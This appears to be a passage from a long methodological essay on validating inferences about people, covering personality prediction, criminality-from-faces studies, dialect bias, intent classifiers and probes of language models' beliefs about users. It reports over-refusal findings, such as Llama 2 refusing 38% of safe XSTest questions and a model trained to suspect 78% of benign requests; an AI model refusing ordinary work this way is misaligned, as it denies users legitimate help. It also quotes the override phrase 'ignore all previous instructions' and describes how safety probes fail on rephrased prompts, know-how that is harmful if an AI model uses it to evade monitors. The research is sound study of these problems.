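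A matrix can distinguish a trait only from the other traits included in it. Showing that a violence score differs from an interest in art would be easy. The company needs to include the traits that the score is likely to be measuring instead of violence, such as distress, swearing and youth.

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) describes a study similar to the worked example. The researchers asked 108 adults to record a one-minute diary about the most significant event of each day, for about two weeks. Six language models rated the transcripts, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The models' scores for negative affectivity, roughly a tendency to distress, correlated .54 with ratings of the same trait from clinical interviews. Their scores for antagonism, which includes aggression towards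 other people, correlated less than .15 with the interview ratings of antagonism but .36 with those of negative affectivity. A company using the antagonism score to find hostile people would therefore have been using a better measure of distress than of hostility.

### Personality inferred from digital traces

Researchers testing inferences from online behaviour have most often studied personality, usually the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reviewed 220 papers that predicted personality from data such as social media posts and phone records. Only 44 of them explicitly described separate stages for training, tuning and testing a model. Among those of the 44 that reported usable figures, the credible upper limit for the correlation between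 predicted and self-reported traits was between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait. Scores for the same trait from two Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at between 0.6 and 0.9.

Models agreed much better with strangers' impressions of people than with people's own reports. In one study, a model predicted extraversion from people's favourite Flickr pictures, and its predictions correlated at 0.70 with strangers' ratings and at 0.28 with self-reports. Novikov and colleagues suggest that this is because the strangers and the model had the same data, whereas people answering a questionnaire know other things about themselves. The contractors who label conversations for a violence classifier, like the strangers, judge people from the same data as the model.

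Few of the papers that Novikov and colleagues reviewed checked anything except whether predictions agreed with the labels. They found only one that came close to testing discriminant validity, by comparing its predictions with a range of other self-reported measures. In two studies that reported the relevant correlations, predicted traits correlated with one another more strongly than self-reported traits did, as would be expected if using the same method to predict every trait inflated the correlations.

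The models also lost accuracy when researchers applied them to new kinds of text. In one experiment with Facebook posts and transcribed speech, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.60 in one direction and from 0.61 to 0.53 in the other. Another team trained a model on forum posts that psychology students had rated, then tested it on two sets of texts by people who had described their own personalities. It did worse than guessing the average for everyone. Both the kind of text and the kind of label had changed, so this test can't show which change caused the poor result.

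The evidence on life outcomes was mixed. For instance, software developers with higher predicted openness and agreeableness were more likely to become contributors to Apache projects. But researchers rarely stated in advance which relationships they expected, so almost any pattern could count as a success.

Nor can a developer assume that an inferred trait predicts whatever the questionnaire predicts. If the inferred score correlates *a* with the questionnaire, and the questionnaire correlates *b* with an outcome, the score's own correlation with the outcome can lie anywhere in the range

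*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.40, the range runs from −0.64 to almost 1. Real measures seldom reach such extremes, but only a direct test can show where in the range a score falls.

Later work with language models has produced both lower and higher figures. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), three models rated people from interview transcripts. Repeated runs gave nearly the same ratings, with perfect agreement for conscientiousness, but no correlation with the participants' own answers exceeded 0.27. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 518 of the interviews. Prompting a model for ratings gave correlations near zero. Training a model on the participants' questionnaire scores raised the correlation to 0.718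 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness, well above the limit in the 2021 review, but the correlation for openness stayed slightly below zero.

These high figures come from a single test group of about 100 people. The participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured people, students and members of the public. Each study asked its own questions, so if the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could score well partly by recognising which study a transcript came from. Calculating the correlation within each group would show how much of the result remains without this cue.

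Researchers can also explain away a failed matrix. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 traits, once using features extracted by a word-list tool and once using features extracted by a language model. Across the posts, the two scores for the same trait correlated only .06 on average. They attribute this to calibration, meaning that the methods use the scale differently, and point out that within a single post the two profiles of 26 scores correlated .71 on average.

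The calibration explanation doesn't work, because correlations ignore differences of scale. If one method always gave double the other's score, the correlation would be 1. The profiles probably match because both methods rank the traits in a similar order for nearly everyone. If both rate nearly every writer higher on kindness than on gambling, for example, their profiles will match even if neither method can distinguish one writer from another. Forer's students similarly accepted identical personality sketches because the descriptions fit nearly everyone.

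### Detectors that disagree

A company can also compare two detectors that are meant to detect the same thing. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) did this for hostility towards chatbots in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, using 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly sessions in which people were trying out and comparing models. One detector was a list of word patterns for insults, threats, attempts to override the chatbot's rules and similar behaviour. The other was the harassment and hate categories of OpenAI's moderation model.

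Of about 1.5 million user messages, the word list flagged 31,755 and the moderation model flagged 16,484. Both flagged only 3,240, or 7% of those that either one flagged. Cohen's kappa was 0.12.

The two detectors tended to flag different kinds of message. The word list caught messages such as "ignore all previous instructions", which contain nothing toxic, while the moderation model caught requests for racist jokes, which may be polite to the chatbot. To check the flags, Zeng and colleagues had another language model judge samples of them, and one of the researchers rechecked 107 of its judgements. Among messages that only the moderation model had flagged, 8.1% were hostile to the chatbot. Among those that both detectors had flagged, only 35% were hostile, because many of the rest were erotica and role-play full of swearing. After correcting for false alarms, the researchers estimated that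 0.90% of messages mistreated the chatbot, whereas at least one detector had flagged 3.0%.

Given the low kappa, "hostile user" would be a misleading name for either list. The low kappa isn't evidence that the moderation model is bad at detecting toxic content, since nobody designed the model to find rudeness to chatbots.

Detectors can disagree even when they share a definition. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built four detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions or pressing a lonely user to stay. The detectors score the chatbot's replies, not the user. Two were small trained classifiers, one was a language-model judge, and the fourth was a cascade in which the judge had to confirm a classifier's flag. On held-out data with human labels they performed about equally well, with F1 scores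 from 0.71 to 0.79. On real conversations, the share of replies they flagged varied widely:

| Detector | 6,237 replies from conversations linked to delusions | 10,066 replies from general use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 32.7% | 3.8% |
| Language-model judge | 21.5% | 0.4% |
| Cascade | 14.9% | 1.5% |

For general use, the highest rate is more than nine times the lowest. The cascade flags a reply only when the judge also flags it, so it should never flag more replies than the judge does alone. In general use, however, it flagged nearly four times as many, which may be because the judge's answers varied between runs.

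All four detectors rank the conversations linked to delusions as worse, so they could be used to compare the two sources, but not to support a statement such as "3.8% of replies are risky". Akpinar and colleagues treat the rates as descriptive and warn against using the flags to judge particular users.

### When the comparison itself misleads

A score may correlate weakly with another measure because the other measure is flawed. In the diary study, people's own daily reports of antagonism also correlated below .12 with the interviews. Ringwald and colleagues take this to mean that the problem lies in the methods generally and not in the language models. The models' score for each trait correlated most strongly with the daily self-reports of that same trait, at .42 on average. Whether the antagonism score looks valid therefore depends on whether it is compared with the self-reports or the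 interviews.

Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for why two methods might disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. For the violence classifier, a third method could help choose between these explanations. Someone planning an attack has good reason to lie to a clinician, so the company might also ask people who know the volunteers well. If the model's scores matched these people's reports but not the interviews, the problem would more likely be with the interviews than with the model.

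The correlation also depends on which users the company interviews. If it interviewed only users with scores above 0.9, the scores would hardly vary, and even a good classifier's scores would correlate weakly with the clinicians' ratings.

Strong agreement can also mislead, particularly when both methods are language models. Suppose the company replaces the clinicians with a second model. The two models' violence scores correlate at 0.80, but the first model's violence score also correlates at 0.72 with the second model's distress score. Only the gap of 0.08 is evidence that the models agree about violence in particular. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which rates the behaviour of chatbots, takes the sensible precautions of using human ratings as its main standard and not letting a model judge other models from the same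 company.

Human raters can share a model's biases, and some biases affect only one trait. If clinicians and the model both associate a dialect with violence but not with distress, the bias will raise the correlation between their violence ratings and leave the other correlations almost unchanged. The correlation matrix will then look like stronger evidence of validity than it would have without the bias.

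## Experimental evidence: changing features that should not affect the inference

If clinicians and a model both associate a dialect with violence, comparing their ratings won't reveal that association. An experimenter can test for it by rewriting the conversations in a different dialect and having the model score them again. The experiment usually takes few resources, and it doesn't require knowing which users are actually violent.

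### Three tests

The simplest test is to change something that should be irrelevant and see whether the score changes. The chatbot company could take 500 conversations, replace the swear words with mild ones, and compare each user's two scores. An average change near zero would not show that swearing has no effect, because half the scores might have risen by 0.2 while the other half fell by 0.2. The company should also score the original conversations twice, since some systems score the same text slightly differently each time. If 6 users cross the 0.9 threshold when the company rescores the same text, and 70 cross it when the swear words are replaced, most of those 70 changes are due to the swearing.

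If the company says the score measures a disposition, scores of 0.95 before the edit and 0.60 after it can't both be right, because the user is the same person. A developer might argue that swearing is a fair clue because violent people swear more. That argument has some force if the score is only a forecast, but less if it is meant to measure a disposition.

A model that gave everybody a score of 0.5 would pass any test that changes only irrelevant features. The company therefore also has to change only the relevant feature and check whether the score responds. For example, it might take a conversation in which a man asks when his neighbour gets home because he wants to return a ladder, and change one sentence so that he wants to ambush the neighbour. If the score barely rises, it probably depends on the topic or the tone.

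The remaining test is to train the same pipeline on a meaningless target. If it appears to succeed there too, its success on the real target is weak evidence that the inference is valid. Usually this means shuffling the labels at random, which should reduce accuracy to chance. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any shortcut, so a model that depends entirely on a shortcut will drop to chance and pass the test.

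A better meaningless target keeps the suspected shortcut but removes the construct. Suppose again that the company has court records of assaults from only one country, while its negative cases come from everywhere. It could train the same pipeline to separate peaceful users in that country from peaceful users elsewhere. If the AUC is 0.93 on this task and 0.95 for "violence", recognising the country could account for almost all of the pipeline's performance on "violence".

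### Wu and Zhang's criminal faces

Wu and Zhang (2016) revived Lombroso's question by training classifiers to tell criminals from other men by their faces. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* presents the study with a reply to its critics. The study used 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. The 1,126 photographs of "non-criminals" came from the internet. Of the 730 photographs of "criminals", 330 came from police notices about wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement.

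Wu and Zhang removed the backgrounds, reduced each face to 80 by 80 grey pixels and evened out the brightness. The best of their four classifiers, a neural network, was right 89.51% of the time, with an AUC of 0.954. Calling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

They checked this result by labelling the same photographs at random. Accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only an intrinsic difference between the two sets of faces could explain the original figure. The check shows that the classifiers had not simply memorised noise, but it can't show that they had learned anything about criminals. Every "criminal" photograph came from the police and every other photograph came from the web, so randomising the labels broke their link to the source of the photographs as well as to any supposed difference in character.

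Bowyer, King and colleagues make this their main objection in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020). They looked most closely at a later study, by Hashemi and Hall, that reported 97% accuracy. All of its "criminal" images came from one American collection of printed mugshots digitised with a single model of camera, while its "non-criminal" images came from five collections of photographs taken directly of live people. The two groups also had different file formats. One of the two researchers told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract the study.

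Bowyer and colleagues then showed that a difference in image source can easily be mistaken for criminality. They took 1,721 faces from the mugshot collection and 1,721 from a standard research collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild. A simple classifier that used only the directions of edges in each image told the two sets apart with 95.86% accuracy on held-out photographs. They next gave it 689 faces from a third collection, FERET, whose subjects they expected to have few convictions or none, and it classed 63% of them as criminals.

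Someone who believes that criminality can be detected from faces could say that this classifier reached 95.86% by detecting it too, but the 63% is much harder to explain that way. An even cleaner experiment would train the same classifier to separate two collections of photographs of ordinary people, since no difference in criminality could then help it. Bowyer and colleagues did not have Wu and Zhang's photographs, so their experiment shows that the source of the photographs could have produced the 2016 result, not that it did.

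Wu and Zhang added enough random noise to drown out any trace of a particular camera, and the network still got 76.88% right. Without the noise, classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth got between 79% and 84% right. Camera traces alone therefore probably don't explain all of these results.

The source of a photograph can affect the person's expression as well as the camera used. Wu and Zhang say that organisations such as law firms and estate agents took most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites. People have a reason to look pleasant in such pictures. In the criminals' photographs, the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the two corners of the mouth was on average 19.6% smaller, and the upper lip was more curved. A slight smile widens the mouth and flattens the upper lip, so smiling non-criminals would produce both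 differences. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that were "somewhat more relaxed". A relaxed face is still an expression, and they admit that they did not control for faint expressions. They also could not control for social class, and they guessed that accuracy would fall if they did.

One of their smaller experiments directly changed an irrelevant feature, the surroundings. They took four casual photographs of each of ten male students in different places and found that the verdicts were consistent more than 83% of the time, which they offered as evidence of robustness. But a student's criminal tendencies don't change between snapshots, so the setting may have changed the verdict up to about one time in six.

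Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of the classifier and conceded that treating convictions as ground truth had been a serious oversight. Bowyer and colleagues think the label itself is incoherent. They imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. To label them, a developer has to decide whether his face was criminal all along or became so at some point, and neither answer is plausible.

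For researchers who want to continue regardless, Bowyer and colleagues suggest comparing identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. They also propose that journals reject any such study in which the images for each label come from a different source. The rule would also help in other fields, such as recognising relatives from photographs. In one popular dataset for that task, each parent and child were cropped from the same picture, and just comparing the colours of the two crops identified relatives better than several published algorithms did.

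### Wang and Kosinski's dating profiles

Wang and Kosinski's 2018 study of sexual orientation avoided this fault because all its main photographs came from one dating website. They ran 35,326 images of white Americans through VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise the same person in different pictures. It turned each face into 4,096 numbers, which a simple statistical model used to classify the person as gay or straight. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person, the model correctly identified which was which 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

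The dispute is mostly about why this worked. Wang and Kosinski acknowledged that grooming played a part but emphasised face shape. They reported that gay men had narrower jaws and longer noses on average, and linked this to a theory about hormone exposure before birth.

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed that how people choose to present themselves could explain the result. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians did, gay people of both sexes wore glasses more than straight people did, and straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than same-sex-attracted men of that age to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Wang and Kosinski had tentatively linked straight men's darker skin in the averaged photographs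 to testosterone, but it could come from working outdoors.

When one of two women was a lesbian, knowing only whether each wore eyeshadow was enough to identify her 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on topics such as lipstick, hair length and glasses, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the network's 71%. Height, a physical trait that differs slightly between the groups, gave only 51%.

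Apparent face shape could also depend on the camera angle. A photograph from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think straight men tend to take selfies from that angle. VGG-Face is supposed to ignore such effects, but another researcher used its output to determine which way a head was turned, with 100% accuracy in 576 test images.

This survey shows that presentation is enough to match the network's accuracy for women, but not that the network used presentation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no comparable figure for men, for whom the network was more accurate.

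In *Author Note*, an online reply, Kosinski and Wang argue that the model performed about as well on Facebook pictures, and that the outline of the face alone gave more than 70% accuracy for men and 60% for women. The Facebook result shows that the finding isn't limited to dating sites. But people choose their Facebook pictures too, and a low camera angle changes the outline of the jaw in a picture.

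Two replications then changed the photographs. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, used about 20,000 dating photographs from many countries and reached 68% for men and 77% for women with one image per person. A new model trained on the same faces, each shrunk to a grid of five by five coloured squares, still reached 63% and 72%, although such a grid is too coarse to show the shape of a jaw. Balancing the groups for beards or glasses made little difference, so neither alone explains the result. The outline of the face was among the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's.

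In the dissertation *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the 2018 study, covered the middle of each photograph with increasingly large rectangles. Even with 96.7% of the picture hidden, leaving only a thin border, a model could guess sexual orientation better than chance. It could also do so when Wang averaged the whole picture into a single pixel. Gay men's photographs were brighter than straight men's, and the background was brighter by about as much as the face, which suggests that lighting explains why gay men's skin looked lighter.

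Both researchers trained a new model on each kind of damaged photograph. Their results show that the border and the brightness contain usable clues, but not how far the original model relied on them. Measuring that requires giving altered photographs to a model that has already been trained. Leuner tried this with three people who had each posed once to look stereotypically gay and once to look straight. Each of three models gave the same label to both pictures of each person. Leuner calculated a 0.2% probability of this happening by chance, but that assumes the models make independent errors, and Leuner had trained all three on the same photographs. The test also used only six pictures, which is too few to settle much.

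### What a controlled correlation can support

Kosinski later ran a study with much tighter controls, although it concerned politics. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2023) reports on 591 participants, mostly students, at an American university. They put on black T-shirts, removed their jewellery and make-up, pulled back their hair and faced the camera with a neutral expression. After the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, a model's predictions correlated .22 with how liberal or conservative the participants said they were. Human raters did about as well, at .21.

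Grooming and camera angle can hardly explain this result. Ethnicity might explain some of it, because the researchers recorded it only as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". If, say, Black and Asian participants differed in their politics, the model could still have used that difference. But a version of the model also predicted the politics of 3,401 politicians in three countries from ordinary photographs, with a correlation of about .13. There may well be a small real association.

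The study didn't test the claim about sexual orientation and face shape, so it doesn't support that claim. Kosinski told the news site PsyPost that much of the signal in social media pictures probably comes from self-presentation, expression and the angle of the head.

A correlation between faces and a trait that survives all these controls still has several possible explanations. Kosinski and colleagues themselves describe three. People might treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes so. Something else, such as genes or family income, might influence both the face and the trait. Or the trait might alter the face over the years, through diet, smoking or habitual smiling. Only some of these explanations would justify saying that a face reveals a person's inner nature.

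For criminality, the face may also affect the label. Suppose 10,000 men look threatening and 10,000 don't, and each group includes 500 robbers. If courts convict 60% of the threatening-looking robbers and 40% of the others, the first group will have 300 convicts and the second 200. A model could then predict convictions from faces even though both groups have the same number of robbers. Standardising the photographs would not remove this correlation, because it comes from the courts. Bowyer and colleagues mention a study that took all its photographs from one source and found that people could pick out the convicted slightly better than chance. Its author warned against using the results in criminal justice.

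In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object to treating the recognition of sexual orientation as a purely biological signal that researchers can study apart from its social setting. People who are openly gay often want others to recognise them, and what counts as a sign depends on time and place. A classifier that relies on such signs could therefore be accurate on one website but useless in another country or ten years later.

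Kosinski and Wang reply that their study was a warning about privacy, and that gay people are in danger from a hostile government whether the clue is a jaw or a pair of glasses. They are right on this point, and Dawei Wang's results make the warning stronger, because covering the face does not fully protect anyone. But while a privacy warning needs only a prediction that works, the claim that gay and straight people have differently shaped faces needs evidence about why the prediction works, which dating photographs can't provide.

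### Hiring software that scores personality

Employers can buy software that infers applicants' personalities, and outsiders can test it without seeing its code. In 2021, reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting, a German public broadcaster, tested a product from the Munich company Retorio that estimated the Big Five traits from short videos. An actress gave the same answers each time, but her scores changed when she put on glasses and when there was a bookshelf in the background.

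The actress's personality had not changed, so the change in her scores was measurement error. Retorio answered that such things also influence ordinary job interviews, which is probably true. That would be a reasonable defence of a product that claimed to predict the impression an applicant makes, but Retorio was selling an assessment of personality.

*An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction in AI hiring* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) more systematically tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that produced personality scores from applicants' résumés or online profiles. The auditors submitted the same applicants' material in versions that differed in ways irrelevant to any job. Crystal frequently gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI persistently linked applicants' documents to other data, often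 incorrectly, so a score could depend on information that wasn't in the résumé.

Comparing applicants' ranks as well as their scores is useful in an audit like this. If the PDF version lowers everyone's conscientiousness score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, and an employer who interviews the top five will choose the same people. But an employer who rejects everyone below 60 will now also reject applicants who would have scored between 60 and 69 with the other version.

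Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid test of personality. They didn't need a better test for comparison, because a lasting trait doesn't change with the file format.

### Dialect and judgements of criminality

Researchers can test language models in a similar way with pairs of texts that mean the same thing. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models matching passages in African American English and Standard American English, with no mention of race, and asked them to judge the writer. Linguists had used the same approach with human listeners since the 1960s, playing recordings of one speaker in two languages or accents.

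In one experiment, the models had to decide whether to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a text the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. None of the texts contained evidence about a crime, so even the lower conviction rate is a bad sign. Measuring only the difference between the dialects would miss this problem.

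The models included GPT-4 and several older systems that few people use now, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful, particularly because it revealed bias that direct questions had missed. The more recent models gave largely favourable answers when asked openly about Black people. A company that tested its violence classifier only by adding the words "I am Black" to a conversation could miss a much larger effect of dialect.

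Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments in German in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. All the models they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and telling a model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing it text in the dialect. Direct questions therefore don't always give the more favourable answer, so an auditor needs to try both direct questions and dialect text.

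Translating a message into standard English to create a matched pair can also make it more formal or less angry, and then nobody can tell which change affected the score. The company could ask speakers of both dialects to check that each pair matches in tone and meaning before any model scores it.

### Alarming words and ordinary requests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built *XSTest*, which includes 250 safe questions that can sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, fully refused 38% of them when it ran with its original safety instructions. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions that resemble the safe ones, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

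A model might refuse a request because it classifies the answer itself as dangerous, so a refusal does not necessarily reflect a judgement about the user. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, measured that judgement directly, and they varied the model instead of the request. They created four sets of training documents about how people use AI chatbots, all based on the same 1,625 situations. For example, each set might describe researchers using a chatbot to review the literature, but in one set they would do so to help the public, in another to advance their careers, in a third just to finish the task, and in the fourth to mislead funders and harm their rivals.

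Kumar and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on each set and then gave them ordinary, benign requests. The copy trained on the set about exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of the requests. None of the other copies did so for more than 2%. It also changed its judgments less when shown a user's earlier requests.

The requests were identical, so the difference between 78% and 2% can't have come from anything the users wrote. The training was artificial, since a real developer would not train a model on thousands of documents describing its users as exploiters, but the model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when such documents made up only 1% of the training text. A company that uses a language model to judge intent could run a simpler version of this experiment by giving several models the same thousand harmless conversations. If one model labels 3% of them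 malicious and another labels 30%, much of the score reflects the model's own expectations.

### The same task with different intents

A classifier must recognise bad intent as well as avoid false alarms triggered by particular words. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a dataset for testing this. It presents each task with benign, dual-use and malicious intent, where "dual-use" means the request could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Because the task stays the same, a classifier can't succeed just by recognising topics that tend to go with each intent, such as bombs with malicious requests and recipes with benign ones.

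Suppose the chatbot company tests two classifiers on 100 tasks written in this way, with these invented results:

| | Malicious versions flagged | Dual-use versions flagged | Benign versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier A** | 90 | 84 | 78 |
| **Classifier B** | 82 | 35 | 6 |

The matched versions show that Classifier A mostly reacts to the topic of a request, while Classifier B responds to its stated purpose. Classifier A catches more malicious requests, and it might look like the better product on an ordinary test set, where most benign requests are about harmless topics. The company's policy staff need to decide whether Classifier B should have flagged 35 of the dual-use requests, because those requests don't contain enough information to reveal what the sender wants.

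Some developers now build the comparison into the classifier. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) train a model to work out the most plausible harmless and harmful readings of a request before deciding between them. A version trained on the WildGuardMix dataset reached an F1 score of 0.89 on held-out examples from that dataset but 0.69 on another dataset, ToxicChat. A version trained on ToxicChat scored 0.84 on ToxicChat and 0.74 on WildGuardMix. The scores may have dropped because the model learned cues peculiar to each dataset, or because the two datasets define "unsafe" differently. Testing on matched requests labelled using a single written definition would help to separate these explanations.

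Even very high accuracy on matched requests shows only that a classifier can identify the purpose stated in a request. That purpose may be false, since a man who wants to ambush his neighbour can still write that he is returning a ladder.

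## Evidence from inside language models: what they represent about their users

A general-purpose language model makes inferences about the people it talks to, including whether they mean harm, so a chatbot company may have something like a violence classifier before it trains one. Researchers can partly read these inferences from the numbers inside the model, which gives an auditor a kind of access that nobody has to a human judge's mind.

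### How a chatbot forms a user model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. A writer's age, country and mood affect what they write next, so a model predicts better if it picks up clues to them. Later training rewards the answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer answers that suit the person asking. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model gives the euro rate, although the user never mentioned living in France.

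A language model's user model is its internal representation of the person it is talking to. Researchers often call each inference in it a "belief", meaning an internal state that affects the model's answers. Nobody designs the user model, so it has no written definitions and no validation study. If a chatbot represents someone as "adversarial", the meaning of that label depends on whatever was in the training text.

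Choi and colleagues infer a model's beliefs about its user from its behaviour. They add a question whose answer depends on an attribute of the user, such as where to renew a driving licence, and check what the model assumes in its answer. They call this assumption a revealed belief. But the added question can distort the result. When they asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female.

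### Reading activations with a probe

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. To build one for gender, a researcher runs conversations by people of known gender through the model, saves the activations *h* from one layer, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b*. The probe predicts "female" when *w*·*h* + *b* is above zero. If it predicts gender well on conversations that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain information about gender.

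Even when a probe finds information about a user in a model's activations, later layers may never use it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals. Researchers can test this by removing the information from the activations and checking whether, say, the model's clothing advice changes. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same probe on random labels to see how much a probe of that kind can learn from noise. As with shuffled labels in any classifier, this won't reveal whether the probe relies on a shortcut.

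A probe can fail to find information that the model does have. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that a model doesn't store its inferences about a user at a fixed position in the text, so a probe that reads only the last word may miss them.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with two other numbers. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from simple inputs alone, such as the words in the conversation. The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the full input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

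(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe scores 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. If the floor is 0.2, the probe covers two-thirds of the gap between floor and ceiling. If the floor is 0.55, it covers only a fifth, and the words alone are enough to explain most of its success.

Garg applied this to four well-known probing studies, including one that reported reading users' demographics from a chatbot's activations. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others. In those cases the model may still represent the attribute, but a high probe score can't show that it does.

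A probe's score can fall because the data contain less information. In one of Garg's controlled tests, a probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The highest possible score also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe was still recovering about four-fifths of what was available. A probe for harmful intent might likewise score worse on short conversations because they contain less evidence.

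### Probes for malicious requests

Several research groups have proposed probes as safety filters because harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what such probes respond to. Their probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the datasets used for training.

They then tried a much cruder method on the same data, counting only words and short word sequences. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. In Garg's terms, the floor was so high that the probes had little room to exceed it.

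One probe on a version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 99.4% on the kind of data it was trained on but recognised none of the harmful prompts in a new dataset, HarmBench. It correctly passed 89.8% of the prompts in a new harmless dataset, so it was labelling nearly all unfamiliar prompts harmless.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts are harmless, so every error is a false alarm. GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts. This kept their meaning but removed the phrasing typical of the harmful dataset. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes classified correctly for one dataset, AdvBench.

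| Model | Original harmful prompts | Cleaned prompts, same phrasing | Cleaned prompts, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The middle column shows that the probes raised false alarms on about three-quarters of the harmless prompts. Since rephrasing removed most of the errors, the probes must have relied heavily on the structure of the requests. Individual words also affected the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest.

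The models did much better than the probes when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, with accuracy of at least 96.5% on two harmful and two harmless datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harm and that the probes fail to pick up this ability. That seems likely, but they asked about the original prompts, not the cleaned ones. Some of the models may also have been trained on these public datasets.

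Probes can still be useful detectors. Barez and colleagues describe one that identified when a model's hidden misbehaviour was about to appear, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers could check the probe's accuracy because they had deliberately trained the misbehaviour into the model and knew exactly when it would occur. A company probing for a user's intent has no known correct answers to check against.

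### Four attributes along one direction

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked the model what it inferred about users instead of relying on external labels. They used roughly 27,000 ordinary chats from WildChat, a public collection, and 31,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get round models' safety rules. For each one, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. Five were demographic, such as gender and income. The other eight concerned the user's purpose and manner, including emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They recorded the probability of each answer and averaged the results across different wordings and orders of the options.

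The next step was to compress these beliefs. Holmov and colleagues took the activations *h* at the end of a conversation and multiplied them by a matrix *A*, which reduced 4,096 numbers to 128:

*v* = *Ah*.

A second matrix, *B*, turned *v* back into a full-length list, which they added to the activations of another copy of the same model. This copy was given the question about the user but not the conversation. They adjusted *A* and *B* to bring its answers as close as possible to those of the copy that was given both. Because the second copy's only information about the user came through *v*, those 128 numbers had to contain the information that the answers depended on.

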